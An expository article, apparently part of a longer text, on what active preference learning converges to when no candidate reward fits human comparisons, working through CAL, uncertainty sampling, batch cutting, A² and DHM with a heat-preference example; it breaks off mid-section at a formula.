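# What active preference learning converges to when no candidate reward matches human judgments

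## Learning a reward by asking for comparisons, and what can go wrong with the list of candidates

Active preference learning is a method for working out what a person wants from a series of choices between two options. A computer program, called the learner, starts with a list of candidate accounts of the person's taste. It decides which two options to show next and uses the answers to settle on a candidate. Engineers use the method to teach robots how to move around people, and developers of language models use it to decide which pairs of answers to send to human raters. Researchers have also tried it on moral questions, such as how to ration health care. Most of the theory assumes that one of the candidates is right. If none is, which candidate the learner settles on depends on details of the method that would hardly matter if one were right.

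### Comparisons, rewards and the Bradley–Terry model

In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two options and reports which one they prefer. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the usual reason for asking for comparisons, which is that people find it far easier to state a preference than to give each option a calibrated score.

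The learner tries to explain the person's answers with a reward function, which gives every option a number, higher for better. An option can be a dish, a chatbot's reply or a trajectory, which is the whole sequence of states a robot passes through while doing a job. If R(A) is the reward of option A, the simplest model of a choice is that the person prefers A to B exactly when R(A) is greater than R(B).

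Most work narrows this down further, to rewards that are linear in a set of features. A feature is a measurable property of an option, and a linear reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. In one simulated task from *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The features that matter are the distance to a laptop, the height above the table, the distance to a human and how upright the cup stays. Learning the person's taste then means learning a weight for each feature. The reward can't account for anything the features leave out.

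People do not answer with perfect consistency, so the learner also needs a model of how rewards turn into answers. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring A to B is a logistic function of the reward difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

When two options have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If the rewards differ by 1, the better option's chance rises to about 73%, and if they differ by 3, to about 95%. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to a 1928 paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo; Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the statistics, explains that with linear rewards, fitting the model amounts to a logistic regression on the feature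 differences between the two options. It also points out that comparisons identify only differences in reward, so adding ten to every option's reward changes no prediction.

The formula makes the strong assumption that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If a person picks A over B with odds of 2 to 1, and B over C with odds of 3 to 1, the formula implies odds of 6 to 1 for A over C. A person whose actual odds for A over C were 4 to 1 would still rank the three options in a sensible order, but no assignment of rewards would reproduce all three odds.

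### Why the learner chooses its questions

Human answers take time and money, and a well-chosen question can be as informative as thousands of random ones. The textbook example is a search for a threshold on a line. Suppose a person has an ideal spiciness between 0 and 1 and prefers whichever of two dishes is closer to it. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) studies this kind of preference in any number of dimensions, and notes that each comparison reveals which side of the midpoint between the two options the ideal lies on.

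Suppose the ideal is 0.6. The learner first offers two dishes whose midpoint is 0.5, and the person takes the hotter one, so the ideal lies above 0.5. The person then takes the milder dish from pairs with midpoints 0.75 and 0.625, and the hotter dish from a pair with midpoint 0.5625. These four answers place the ideal between 0.5625 and 0.625. Each further answer halves that range, so twenty answers in total narrow it to about a millionth of the scale. Reaching the same precision with random questions takes on the order of a million of them, because the answers to most would already follow from earlier ones. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives the general rule for thresholds: reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε labels if the questions are random and about log(1/ε) if they are chosen.

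The saving is just as large for a full ranking. A thousand dishes on a line make 499,500 pairs, whose midpoints cut the line into 499,501 stretches if no two coincide. If each question halves the number of remaining stretches, nineteen answers are enough to find the one containing the person's ideal, which determines their complete ranking. Random questions succeed only if they include the two pairs whose midpoints lie immediately on either side of the ideal, so, as Jamieson and Nowak find, a random questioner has to ask about nearly all the pairs.

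Outside such simple cases there is no obvious halfway point, so learners score each question by how informative its answer would be. Merker and colleagues pick the pair whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the weights. Liu and colleagues show that, under the Bradley–Terry model, the information in a comparison grows with the feature difference between the options and with p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of the two answers. This second factor is 0.25 when both answers are equally likely and under 0.05 when one has a 95% probability. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) adds that a large uncertainty about a reward difference may not be worth reducing. If the whole confidence interval lies above zero, it is already clear which option has the higher reward, and the learner gains more from a pair whose interval is narrower but includes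 zero.

All these rules score a question by what its answer would reveal about the candidates on the list, which is separate from whether the list contains a good candidate.

### The seasoning example

In a small example of the problem, a person wants a heat level of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, as before, and prefers whichever dish is closer to that level. The learner has only two candidate rewards, "hotter is better" and "milder is better", and neither matches the person's preferences across the whole scale.

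Suppose two heat levels, a and b, are drawn independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The person prefers the hotter dish exactly when the midpoint (a + b)/2 is below their ideal of 0.6, which means a + b is below 1.2. If each pair is a point in a square with sides of length 1, the pairs with a + b above 1.2 fill a triangle in the top right corner. Its slanting edge meets the right side of the square at b = 0.2 and the top side at a = 0.2, so its two short sides have length 0.8 and its area is 0.8 × 0.8 / 2 = 0.32. "Milder is better" is therefore right on 32% of pairs and "hotter is better" on the other 68%. For any ideal t between 0.5 and 1, the same calculation gives "hotter is better" an error rate of 2(1 − t)², so we can adjust how poorly the list fits the person's judgments by changing t. At t = 0.9, the error rate is only 2%.

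The two candidates form the reward class, the fixed set of reward functions the learner chooses from. A problem is realizable if some reward in the class reproduces every judgment, apart from random noise. Misfit, usually called "misspecification" in the literature, means that no reward in the class reproduces the judgments, even with noise removed. The seasoning example shows misfit. The halving search in the previous section was realizable because its class contained every possible ideal. Current work still relies on realizability. Zhao and Jun assume it in their theory, and the simulated people in Merker and colleagues' experiments answer according to weights that the learner could in principle find.

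A learned reward is scored on the reference distribution of comparisons, here the uniform draw of a and b. The query distribution is the distribution of comparisons the learner asks about, and it differs from the reference distribution once the learner starts to choose its questions. If the learner asked only about dishes of heat 0.6 and above, the person would always take the milder one. "Milder is better" would then match every answer but still be wrong on 68% of the reference distribution. Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006), in *Agnostic Active Learning*, identify this mismatch as the main new challenge when realizability no longer holds. In a realizable problem without noise, a single contradicting answer rules out a candidate, whichever distribution the question came from. When no candidate matches the person's judgments, one that does badly on the questions may still be the best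 available on the reference distribution.

The best-in-class reward is the reward in the class that contradicts the fewest judgments under the reference distribution. The best-in-class error, ν, is the share of judgments it still contradicts. Here the best-in-class reward is "hotter is better" and ν is 0.32. An agnostic learner is guaranteed an error close to ν, however large ν is, without assuming realizability.

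The version space is the set of rewards that the answers so far have not ruled out. A survivor is a reward still in the version space when questioning stops. The disagreement region is the set of comparisons on which at least two rewards in the version space imply different answers. Only these comparisons can help separate the remaining candidates. In the seasoning example, the region at first contains every pair of unequal heats, and it is empty once a single reward remains.

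The faster the disagreement region shrinks, the fewer comparisons a cautious learner needs to request. The disagreement coefficient, θ (theta), measures how fast the region shrinks as the version space closes in on the best-in-class reward. Two rewards are r apart if they give different answers on a share r of the reference distribution. For each r, we find the probability that a random comparison falls in the disagreement region of all rewards within distance r of the best one, and divide it by r. The coefficient is the largest value of this ratio over all r. For thresholds on a line, Dasgupta obtains θ = 2, because the rewards within r of the best one occupy a stretch of probability r on each side of it. In the seasoning example, the two rewards disagree everywhere, so they are at distance 1 and θ = 1.

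### Noise, missing features and cycles

Answers can fail to match the class for three different reasons, and more questions cure only one of them.

Random noise is the mildest problem. People sometimes answer the same comparison differently on different days. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of kidney allocation that gave participants six comparisons repeatedly over ten daily sessions. On some of them, 10–18% of answers differed from the participant's own majority choice. Repetition averages this noise out, and the Bradley–Terry model allows for it, so noise alone is not misfit. However, Balcan and colleagues treat both misfit and randomness as sources of noise, and their minimum error rate, ν, includes both. If a tenth of the answers are random slips, ν is 0.1 even when the right reward is in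 the class.

The second kind consists of stable judgments that contradict the class because they depend on something it cannot express. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, encountered this in simulated driving, where engineers usually write the features by hand and a poor set can leave the model unable to capture a user's preferences. Keswani and colleagues list several ways it could arise in moral judgment. Someone may give the number of a patient's dependents more weight if the patient is young, which no fixed weight on dependents can imitate. Another person may apply a cut-off, such as whether a patient is over 50, and ignore the exact age. Or a person may use a fact that the learner never sees. The seasoning example also belongs here, because the reward that fits that person (minus the distance from 0.6) is not in the class.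 Yet over random pairs, the tally alone (68 "hotter" to 32 "milder") would be the same if the person believed that hotter is better and slipped on 32% of answers.

In the third kind, the judgments form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. No reward function can reproduce these judgments, because R(A) would have to exceed itself, so enlarging the class does not help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces such cycles to different attributes dominating different comparisons.

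Keswani and colleagues also discuss people whose preferences change during the questioning. The learner then has no fixed target to converge to until those preferences stop changing.

### What might converge

"Converges" can refer to at least five things, and a learner can succeed at one while failing at another. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) makes the choice explicit by stating its goal as a learned reward that matches the true one "under some metric".

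The set of surviving candidates may shrink to a single reward or to nothing. A learner that fits a model by maximum likelihood has a single estimate at every step, which may approach a fixed reward. A Bayesian learner, such as that of Merker and colleagues, instead has a posterior, a probability distribution over the candidate weights, which may concentrate around one point. This doesn't show that the point is correct, because when no candidate is correct, the posterior can only put probability on wrong ones.

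The error rate is the share of the reference distribution on which the learned reward picks the wrong option. It can converge even when the estimate does not. If the person's ideal heat had been 0.5, both candidates would have been wrong on exactly half of all pairs, and a learner could have switched between them forever without changing its error rate.

The last thing to consider is behaviour, meaning what a system does with the reward it has learned. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stress that the learned reward is used to train an agent, not to compare trajectories, and that this mismatch can lead to poor policies. Regret measures how much worse the chosen behaviour is than the best available, by the person's own judgment. If the person's satisfaction falls one for one with the distance from a heat of 0.6, a cook who acts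 on "hotter is better" serves a dish of heat 1, for a regret of 0.4, and a cook who acts on "milder is better" serves a dish of heat 0, for a regret of 0.6.

A reward can have low regret but high error, or the reverse. Zhao and Jun object to judging a reward by its regret because one that identifies the best of three replies has no regret even if it ranks the other two in the wrong order, and they want every pair right. Liu and colleagues worry about the reverse case, a reward that is accurate on average over the comparisons but badly wrong about the option it scores highest.

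On where an active learner ends when no reward in its class matches the person's judgments, there are five rival answers:

- It ends with an empty set, because sooner or later some answer contradicts every reward in the class.
- It ends with a single survivor, and the order of the questions decides which reward that is.
- It ends with the best reward in the class, or with one whose error is close to ν.
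- It approaches a limit that depends on which questions it asked, and that limit may not be the best reward in the class.
- It has no limit, and its estimate or posterior keeps moving however many answers arrive.

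## Eliminating every reward that contradicts an answer

The most direct way to learn from comparisons is to discard every reward that contradicts an answer. A learner that asks one question at a time, and only where the remaining candidates disagree, cannot run out of candidates this way, despite a common warning that it will if none of them fits the person. One candidate remains at the end, and the order of the questions can determine which.

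### The Cohn–Atlas–Ladner algorithm

Cohn, Atlas and Ladner proposed the standard version in 1994, and it goes by their initials, CAL. Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of convergence in active learning*, sets it out formally. In the terms used here, the steps are:

1. Put every reward in the class into the version space.
2. Draw a comparison at random from the reference distribution.
3. If all the rewards in the version space give the same answer to it, take that as the person's answer and return to step 2.
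4. If they disagree, put the comparison to the person, delete every reward that gives the other answer, and return to step 2.
5. Stop when the budget of questions runs out, or when no further comparison divides the survivors. Return any survivor.

CAL skips every question whose answer it can already infer, but it does not choose among the rest by how informative they are. In a realizable problem without noise, skipping these questions is enough to greatly reduce the number needed. According to Dasgupta, CAL needs about θ × d × log(1/ε) questions to reach an error of ε, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. A learner that chooses questions at random needs about d/ε. Here θ is the disagreement coefficient and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of comparisons for which the class can match every possible combination of answers. In the seasoning example d is 1, because the two rewards can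 produce either answer to a single comparison, but only two of the four possible combinations for a pair of comparisons.

Hanneke's proof shows that active learning needs fewer questions because each round of roughly θ × d questions halves the disagreement region. During a round, any reward that is wrong on more than 1/(2θ) of the current region will almost certainly contradict an answer and be eliminated. The remaining rewards are therefore close to the correct one, and by the definition of θ, rewards that close can disagree on at most half of the old region. The argument works only if the correct reward stays in the version space throughout. Under misfit, a single answer can eliminate even the best-in-class reward.

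### Why the candidates do not run out

Tom Mitchell warns in his 1997 textbook, *Machine Learning*, that wrong answers will eventually empty the version space, given enough examples, and that a similar symptom appears when the answers are right but no candidate can express the truth. In his example, a learner predicts which days someone will enjoy a sport. Six attributes, including the sky and the wind, describe each day, and each candidate rule lists the values it requires, with "any value" allowed. If the person enjoys sunny and cloudy days but not rainy ones, no rule can express that preference, and three days that differ only in their sky (sunny, yes; cloudy, yes; rainy, no) eliminate all 973 rules.

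CAL would never get all three answers. After a yes for the sunny day and a yes for the cloudy day, every surviving rule allows any sky and so predicts a yes for the rainy day, which CAL therefore does not ask about. If the rainy day comes second instead, the surviving rules all require a sunny sky, and CAL infers a no for the cloudy day without asking. Either way 32 rules survive, because each of the other five attributes can be required or left open, and all 32 are wrong about one of the three days. Mitchell's warning is right about examples that a teacher picks, but he also recommends asking about examples on which the surviving rules split, and the symptom will not appear for a learner that does so.

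In general, no finite number of questions can empty the version space. The proof is by induction. Suppose the version space holds at least one reward when a comparison of A and B arrives. If all the remaining rewards rank A and B the same way, CAL skips the question and removes nothing. If they disagree, at least one ranks A higher and at least one ranks B higher, so at least one matches the person's answer and stays. Either answer also eliminates at least one reward, which is how *On the Discrimination Power and Effective Utilization of Active Learning Measures* (2017) defines a discriminating question. CAL therefore asks at most N − 1 questions in a class of N rewards.

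The proof holds however the person answers. A candidate would survive even if they answered by tossing a coin, so survival is not evidence that the candidate matches their judgments.

Market researchers have met this problem in conjoint analysis, where they use a customer's choices to estimate how much the customer values each attribute of a product. The polyhedral method treats each choice as a constraint on those values and picks the next question to cut the remaining set. *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Garcia, 2007) points out that selecting questions this way keeps the set from ever becoming empty and in effect assumes error-free answers. It warns that response errors propagate through the later questions, and *Ellipsoidal Methods* reports that the polyhedral method does badly when error rates are high.

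### When the version space does become empty

The proof applies to a learner that asks one question at a time, where each question has two possible answers and the remaining candidate rewards disagree on which is right. Changing any of these conditions can lead the learner to eliminate every candidate.

Many practical systems collect answers in batches, because people find it easier to answer ten questions in one sitting. The remaining rewards disagree about every question when the learner picks the batch. After the first few answers, they may agree about the rest, but the learner asks those questions anyway. In the seasoning example, suppose a batch contains one pair with heats of 0.1 and 0.3 and another with heats of 0.8 and 1. The person takes the hotter dish from the first pair and the milder dish from the second, which eliminates both rewards. With ten random pairs in a batch, the chance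 of eliminating both is 1 − 0.68¹⁰ − 0.32¹⁰, or about 98%. Batch methods can avoid this by tolerating some contradictions. *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024) proves that its rule very probably never removes the best candidate, so its version space stays non-empty.

Random questions have the same effect if the learner asks them even when the surviving rewards agree. Repeating a question can also empty the version space, because no reward matches two different answers to the same comparison. However, this detects only noise, because a person with steady tastes repeats their answer whether or not the class can express it. A third permitted answer, such as "about the same", can eliminate the rewards on both sides of a disagreement at once.

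The person may also choose what to comment on. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) teach a robot its safety limits through corrections such as "left" or "right", which the user gives whenever the robot's movement seems unsafe. They prove an upper bound on the number of corrections the robot can need if the class of limits it considers contains acceptable ones. If the corrections continue past that bound, the robot reports that the class does not contain what the user wants. CAL gives no such warning, because it stops asking once its candidates agree.

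In an infinite class, the version space can also become empty in the limit. For example, suppose the candidates are all the ideal heats strictly between 0 and 1, and a person always prefers the hotter dish. Each answer places the ideal above the midpoint of the pair, so the survivors are all the ideals between the highest midpoint so far and 1. This range still contains ideals after any finite number of questions, but each ideal is eventually eliminated as the range narrows towards 1. This does no harm here, because the survivors' error rate falls towards zero.

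### How the order of the questions picks the survivor

In the seasoning example, CAL asks one question, because either answer eliminates one of the two rewards. The person takes the hotter dish with probability 68%, which leaves "hotter is better", a reward that is wrong on 32% of pairs. The person takes the milder dish with probability 32%, which leaves "milder is better", which is wrong on 68% of pairs. The expected error is 0.68 × 0.32 + 0.32 × 0.68, or 43.5%.

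The learner has no evidence of a problem, because its reward matches every answer it has received and it has no queries left to make. A passive learner that asked the person about eleven random pairs and kept the reward that contradicted fewer answers would choose the worse reward only about 10% of the time, and more answers would bring that rate towards zero. CAL cannot improve this way, even with an unlimited number of queries allowed.

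Milder misfit makes the bad outcome rarer but no less severe. With an ideal of 0.9, CAL ends on "hotter is better" 98% of the time, but the other 2% of the time it ends on a reward that is wrong on 98% of pairs.

The same thing can happen in a much richer class. Suppose the learner runs the halving search over every possible ideal heat, and the person's ideal is 0.6. The first pair has a midpoint of 0.5, so the person would normally take the hotter dish. But that dish is the only one on the menu with coriander, which the person dislikes, so they take the milder one, and the learner eliminates every ideal above 0.5. The next pairs have midpoints of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375, and the person takes the hotter dish each time, so the surviving ideals close in on 0.5. A reward with an ideal of 0.5 is wrong about every pair whose midpoint lies between 0.5 and 0.6, which is 18% of the reference distribution.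 The reward with an ideal of 0.6 is wrong about almost no pairs, but the answer about one unusual dish eliminated it. No later answer reveals the mistake, because the survivors all agree about the pairs that would reveal it, so the learner never asks about them.

Mitchell notes that the final version space does not depend on the order of the examples if the set of examples is fixed. An active learner has no such guarantee, because earlier answers determine which comparisons it asks about next. *Activized Learning* (2011) concludes that without realizability, a learner cannot discard a candidate after a single mistake, since even the best candidate may be imperfect. Heinzler (2025) makes the same point about noisy labels in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*. This motivates learners that keep near-best candidates.

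### Following the current best guess

In practice, many active learners keep no version space. They fit a single model to the answers so far, query the comparison whose predicted answer is least certain, and refit the model. Dasgupta shows that such a learner can converge to the wrong candidate even with infinitely many labels.

His example sorts points on a line, with a threshold as the model. It applies to the seasoning problem if each point is the midpoint of a pair and the threshold is the person's ideal heat. The midpoints fall into four groups, holding 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the pairs from left to right. The person takes the hotter dish in the first group and the milder dish in the second. In the third, they take the hotter dish in the left half and the milder dish in the right half. In the fourth, they always take the milder dish. No single ideal heat fits all these choices. The best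 threshold lies between the first two groups and is wrong only about the left half of the third, for an error of 2.5%.

A random sample of ten pairs has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of coming entirely from the two large groups. When that happens, the learner places its first threshold near the middle, in the third group, and asks about pairs close by. It settles where the answers in that group switch from "hotter" to "milder", which leaves it wrong about the whole second group, an error of 5%. It never asks about the second group because its current model predicts those answers with high confidence.

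CAL would do better here, though not reliably. It keeps every threshold between the two large groups until an answer rules some out. If the first informative pair comes from the second group, CAL moves to the best threshold. If it comes from the left half of the third group, CAL moves to the 5% threshold and stays there. The second group is twice as likely to come up first, so CAL ends at the 2.5% threshold two times out of three.

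Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss*, partly defend learners that follow their best guess. They study uncertainty sampling, in which the learner fits a model such as logistic regression and asks about a point near its decision boundary. For a linear reward, the boundary consists of the pairs whose two members get equal rewards under the current weights. A small change in the weights changes the model's answers only near this boundary, so the person's answers there, which uncertainty sampling collects, determine whether the change raises or lowers the error rate.

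Their main theorem makes this exact. Let w be the current weights, Z(w) the error rate on the reference distribution and b(w) the density of comparisons at the boundary. For the logistic loss, as the learner picks its question from a larger and larger random pool,

expected gradient from the new answer → ∇Z(w) / (2b(w))

The gradient of the error rate, ∇Z(w), points in the direction in which the error rate rises fastest. Each new answer moves the weights, on average, in a direction that lowers the error rate. This requires a smooth distribution of comparisons, enough regularization (a penalty on large weights) and a gradient that is not already close to zero. Answers to random questions instead move the weights toward lower logistic loss. When no candidate reward matches human judgments, the weights with the lowest logistic loss may not have the lowest error rate.

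Choosing questions can therefore beat asking about everything. Mussmann and Liang built an artificial dataset of four clusters, containing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the data, in which the best line they could draw got one cluster wrong. Logistic regression on randomly chosen data reached an error of 18%. Uncertainty sampling, starting from one labelled point of each class, ended with an error just above 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the starting points.

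The theorem thus shows that uncertainty sampling moves in a sensible direction, but it does not guarantee that it reaches the best reward in the class. Mussmann and Liang interpret Dasgupta's example as a local minimum, a point from which every small step increases the error. The error rates fit this reading. To move from the threshold with 5% error to the one with 2.5%, the learner would have to pass through the gap between the two small groups, where the error is 7.5%. The theorem also does not help with the two-reward seasoning class, where no small steps are possible.

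A larger starting sample makes a bad local minimum less likely. Mussmann and Liang tested this on 25 real datasets, with starting samples from 2 to 7,000 points and ten runs at each size. Both the average error and its spread fell as the starting sample grew. But on most datasets, uncertainty sampling had a higher average error than random sampling at most sizes.

### Batch cutting and the allowance for false answers

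*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the elimination approach to learning rewards with neural networks, which have too many possible settings to list. The learner keeps a sample of 16 networks from the version space and looks for pairs of trajectories on which they disagree. With the standard settings, at least five of the 16 must disagree with the rest before the learner asks about a pair. It collects ten answers and then makes a single cut to the version space.

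A voting function decides what to cut. Each reward gets one vote for every answer in the batch that it reproduces, and in the basic version only rewards with all ten votes stay. If every answer is true, meaning that it matches a correct reward in the class, the number of questions needed for an error of ε with probability 1 − δ is at most of the order of

θ × (d log θ + log(log(1/ε)/δ)) × log(1/ε)

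This is the CAL bound again, with the same slow growth in 1/ε.

Xie and colleagues then prove that, in the basic version, one false answer in any batch eliminates the true reward. The true reward cannot return because the version space only shrinks. To tolerate false answers, they add a conservativeness level, γ, which is an upper limit on the share of false answers in a batch. A reward now stays if it has at least (1 − γ)N votes, rounded down, from a batch of N answers. With ten answers and γ = 0.2, eight votes are enough. If no batch exceeds the limit, the true reward is never eliminated.

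They tested this on six simulated robot tasks. A program answered the comparisons using a known reward, and they flipped a random selection of its answers in each batch. The baseline fitted a Bradley–Terry model to all the answers. The table gives average scores under the known reward over five runs on three of the tasks. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Known reward | Bradley–Terry, no false answers | Batch cutting, no false answers | Bradley–Terry, 30% false | Batch cutting, 30% false |
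|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 148.6 | 143.3 | 137.8 | 42.8 | 111.3 |
| Walking | 472.9 | 444.4 | 459.4 | 277.0 | 417.2 |
| Humanoid standing up | 210.1 | 107.0 | 134.7 | 69.3 | 106.5 |

With 30% false answers, batch cutting kept 79% to 91% of its error-free score, while the Bradley–Terry learner kept 30% to 65% of its own. These runs set γ to the actual rate of false answers, which a real learner would not know. In a separate test on the walking task, with 20% false answers, performance fell sharply at γ = 0 but hardly changed at γ = 0.3. Overestimating the rate somewhat therefore seems safe, although Xie and colleagues expect it to require more questions. Their bound on the number of questions covers only the case where every answer is true. With false answers, they prove that the method keeps the true reward, but not how quickly it eliminates the others.

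This all assumes that the true reward is in the class. When it isn't, the learner should keep the best reward in the class, and every judgment that reward contradicts acts as a false answer. In the seasoning example, the best reward is "hotter is better", and it contradicts 32% of answers. That is only slightly above γ = 0.3, but with batches of ten, "hotter is better" gets the seven votes it needs only about 60% of the time. In 39% of cases neither reward reaches seven and the version space is empty, and in the remaining 1.6% only "milder is better" survives. Raising γ to 0.5 rules out an empty version space, since at least one of the two rewards always gets five votes, but the learner still ends up with the worse reward about 7% of the time.

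In larger classes, a fixed γ can also become too small as learning proceeds. Hanneke notes that as the disagreement region shrinks, the difference in error between two surviving rewards, measured within the region, can grow by a factor of one over the region's probability. This normally helps the learner tell them apart, but the best-in-class reward's contradictions can become concentrated in the same way. Suppose that reward is wrong on 2% of the reference distribution, and all its mistakes are on comparisons that still divide the survivors. It contradicts a fifth of the answers once the region has shrunk to 10% of comparisons, and half once it has shrunk to 4%. By then, a γ of 0.2, ten times the best-in-class error, would no longer protect it. The experiments do not test this, because randomly flipped answers are equally common wherever the learner asks.

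## Keeping the best reward in the class: agnostic algorithms

CAL can discard the best reward in the class after a single answer that contradicts it. An agnostic learner tolerates contradictions, so if the best reward contradicts 2% of the person's judgments, the learner's final error will be close to 2%, regardless of the order of the questions or the cause of the contradictions.

### Dropping a reward only when it is clearly worse

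A reward's observed error rate is the share of answers it contradicts. In a random sample this rate is close to the true error rate, but not equal to it. An agnostic learner therefore gives each reward h a lower bound LB(h) and an upper bound UB(h) on its true error. It sets the bounds wide enough that all of them hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. CAL drops any reward that contradicts an answer, whereas the agnostic rule is:

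drop h if LB(h) > the smallest UB(h′) among the remaining rewards h′

The algorithm keeps the best reward as long as the bounds hold. That reward's lower bound is at most its true error, which is at most any other reward's true error, which is at most that other reward's upper bound.

For a class of N rewards and n random answers, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard result about averages) puts the bounds at the observed rate plus or minus

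m = √(ln(2N/δ) / (2n))

The learner then drops a reward when its observed error exceeds the lowest one by more than 2m. In the seasoning example, N is 2, and we can set δ to 0.05. After ten answers, m is 0.47, so the learner keeps both rewards after a typical split of seven "hotter" to three "milder". After 100 answers, m is 0.15. A split of 68 to 32 gives a gap of 0.36, which is more than 2m, so the learner drops "milder is better". The chance that it drops "hotter is better" instead is at most 5%, compared with 32% for CAL, and a smaller δ lowers it further.

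Batch cutting also tolerates some contradictions, but someone has to guess the share of false answers in advance. The agnostic rule needs no estimate of ν because it compares the rewards with each other.

### A²: elimination in rounds

Balcan and colleagues built the first algorithm with a guarantee of this kind and called it A², for "agnostic active". It works in rounds:

1. Start with every reward in the class.
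2. Draw random comparisons from the current disagreement region and put them to the person.
3. Compute the bounds for every remaining reward from this round's answers, and apply the rule above.
4. If the disagreement region is still at least half as large as at the start of the round, draw a further batch, slightly more than twice the size of the sample so far, and repeat step 3.
5. Once the region has shrunk below half, set the old answers aside and begin a new round with a fresh sample from the smaller region.
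6. Stop when the probability of the region, multiplied by the gap between the smallest upper bound and the smallest lower bound, is at most ε. Return the reward with the smallest upper bound.

The learner checks its bounds many times, and each check could fail. A² allows the k-th check a failure probability of δ/(k(k + 1)), so the probabilities add up to at most δ however many checks there are.

The query distribution in later rounds differs from the reference distribution, which could in principle favour the wrong reward. Balcan and colleagues rule this out by splitting each reward's error into two parts:

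error(h) = P(region) × error of h inside the region + P(outside) × error of h outside it

All the remaining rewards give the same answers outside the region, so they make the same mistakes there. The second part is therefore equal for all of them, and the reward that is best inside the region is also best overall.

The split also explains why the learner needs fewer human judgments. If the region holds 10% of comparisons, the learner only has to compare two rewards to within 10% inside it to compare them to within 1% overall.

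With probability at least 1 − δ, A² either returns a reward whose error is at most ν + ε or never stops. It does stop with any reasonable method of computing the bounds. The proof assumes only that the comparisons are independent draws from a fixed distribution, so the guarantee holds no matter why answers contradict the class. Balcan and colleagues list a mismatch between class and target among the causes it covers, along with randomness and deliberate sabotage.

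For the person who wants a heat of 0.6 but avoids the one dish with coriander, the halving search ended on a reward that is wrong on 18% of pairs. If the coriander dish appears in 1% of pairs drawn from the reference distribution, the reward with an ideal of 0.6 is wrong on at most 1% of them. A² then ends with an error of at most 1% + ε, even if the first answer is about a pair that includes the coriander dish.

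For some classes, A² can find a reward whose error rate is within ε of ν using fewer answers than it would need to estimate that error rate equally precisely. Balcan and colleagues call this property almost contradictory. It arises because A² stops querying comparisons on which the remaining rewards agree, so it never measures how often they are all wrong there and can finish without an accurate estimate of ν.

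### DHM: filling in answers without asking

A² has to keep track of every remaining reward, which is impractical for a large class. Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni, in *A general agnostic active learning algorithm*, replace the list of rewards with a routine that fits a reward to data. Their algorithm, known by their initials as DHM, keeps two sets of comparisons. T holds the comparisons it has put to the person, with the person's answers. S holds comparisons whose answers it has inferred. When a new comparison of A and B arrives, the learner does the following:

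1. Among the rewards that match every answer in S and prefer A, find the one with the fewest errors on T. Call it h_A.
2. Do the same for rewards that prefer B, and call the result h_B.
3. Compute the error rates of both on S and T combined. If h_B's rate is higher by more than a margin Δ, record "A" in S without asking. If h_A's is higher by more than Δ, record "B".
4. Otherwise, ask the person and add the answer to T.

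If no reward that matches S prefers B, the learner records "A" straight away, and vice versa. After the last comparison, it returns the reward that matches S and has the fewest errors on T.

The answers in S are guesses, and under misfit some of them will differ from what the person would have answered. The algorithm still works, for two reasons.

First, false inferred answers shift the error of every remaining reward by the same amount. Suppose two rewards, h and h′, both match S. They give the same answers on S, so if the person would have contradicted k of those answers, both rewards are wrong on the same k comparisons. Let e(h) be the number of errors h makes on T, and let n be the total number of comparisons. The learner computes an error rate of e(h)/n for h, whereas the person's real answers would give (k + e(h))/n. The difference between the error rates of h and h′ is (e(h) − e(h′))/n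 in both cases.

For example, suppose the learner has inferred 900 answers (S), of which 30 are false, and asked for 100 (T). One reward contradicts 20 of the answers in T and another contradicts 35. The learner computes error rates of 2.0% and 3.5%, although the rates on the person's real answers are 5.0% and 6.5%. The difference is 1.5 points either way. A passive learner that asked about all 1,000 comparisons would have found the same difference, because S and T together contain every comparison that arrived.

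Second, the learner never drops the best-in-class reward, h\*. The proof is by induction. Choose Δ so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the observed difference in error between two rewards that match S never exceeds their true difference by more than Δ. At the start S is empty, so h\* matches it. Now suppose h\* matches S so far and the learner infers "A" for a new comparison because the observed error of h_B exceeds that of h_A by more than Δ. If h\* preferred B, its observed error would be at least that of h_B, because h_B has the lowest observed error among the rewards that match S and prefer B. The observed error of h\* would then exceed that of h_A by more than Δ, so its true error would be higher too. But h\* has the lowest true error in the class, so it must prefer A, and it still matches S after the learner adds the new answer.

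This explains why Dasgupta and colleagues say that the inferred labels are completely reliable while the real ones may not be. The inferred labels match what the best reward in the class prefers, but the person's own answers may conflict with that reward.

The margin they use depends on the two rewards:

Δ = β² + β(√error(h_A) + √error(h_B))

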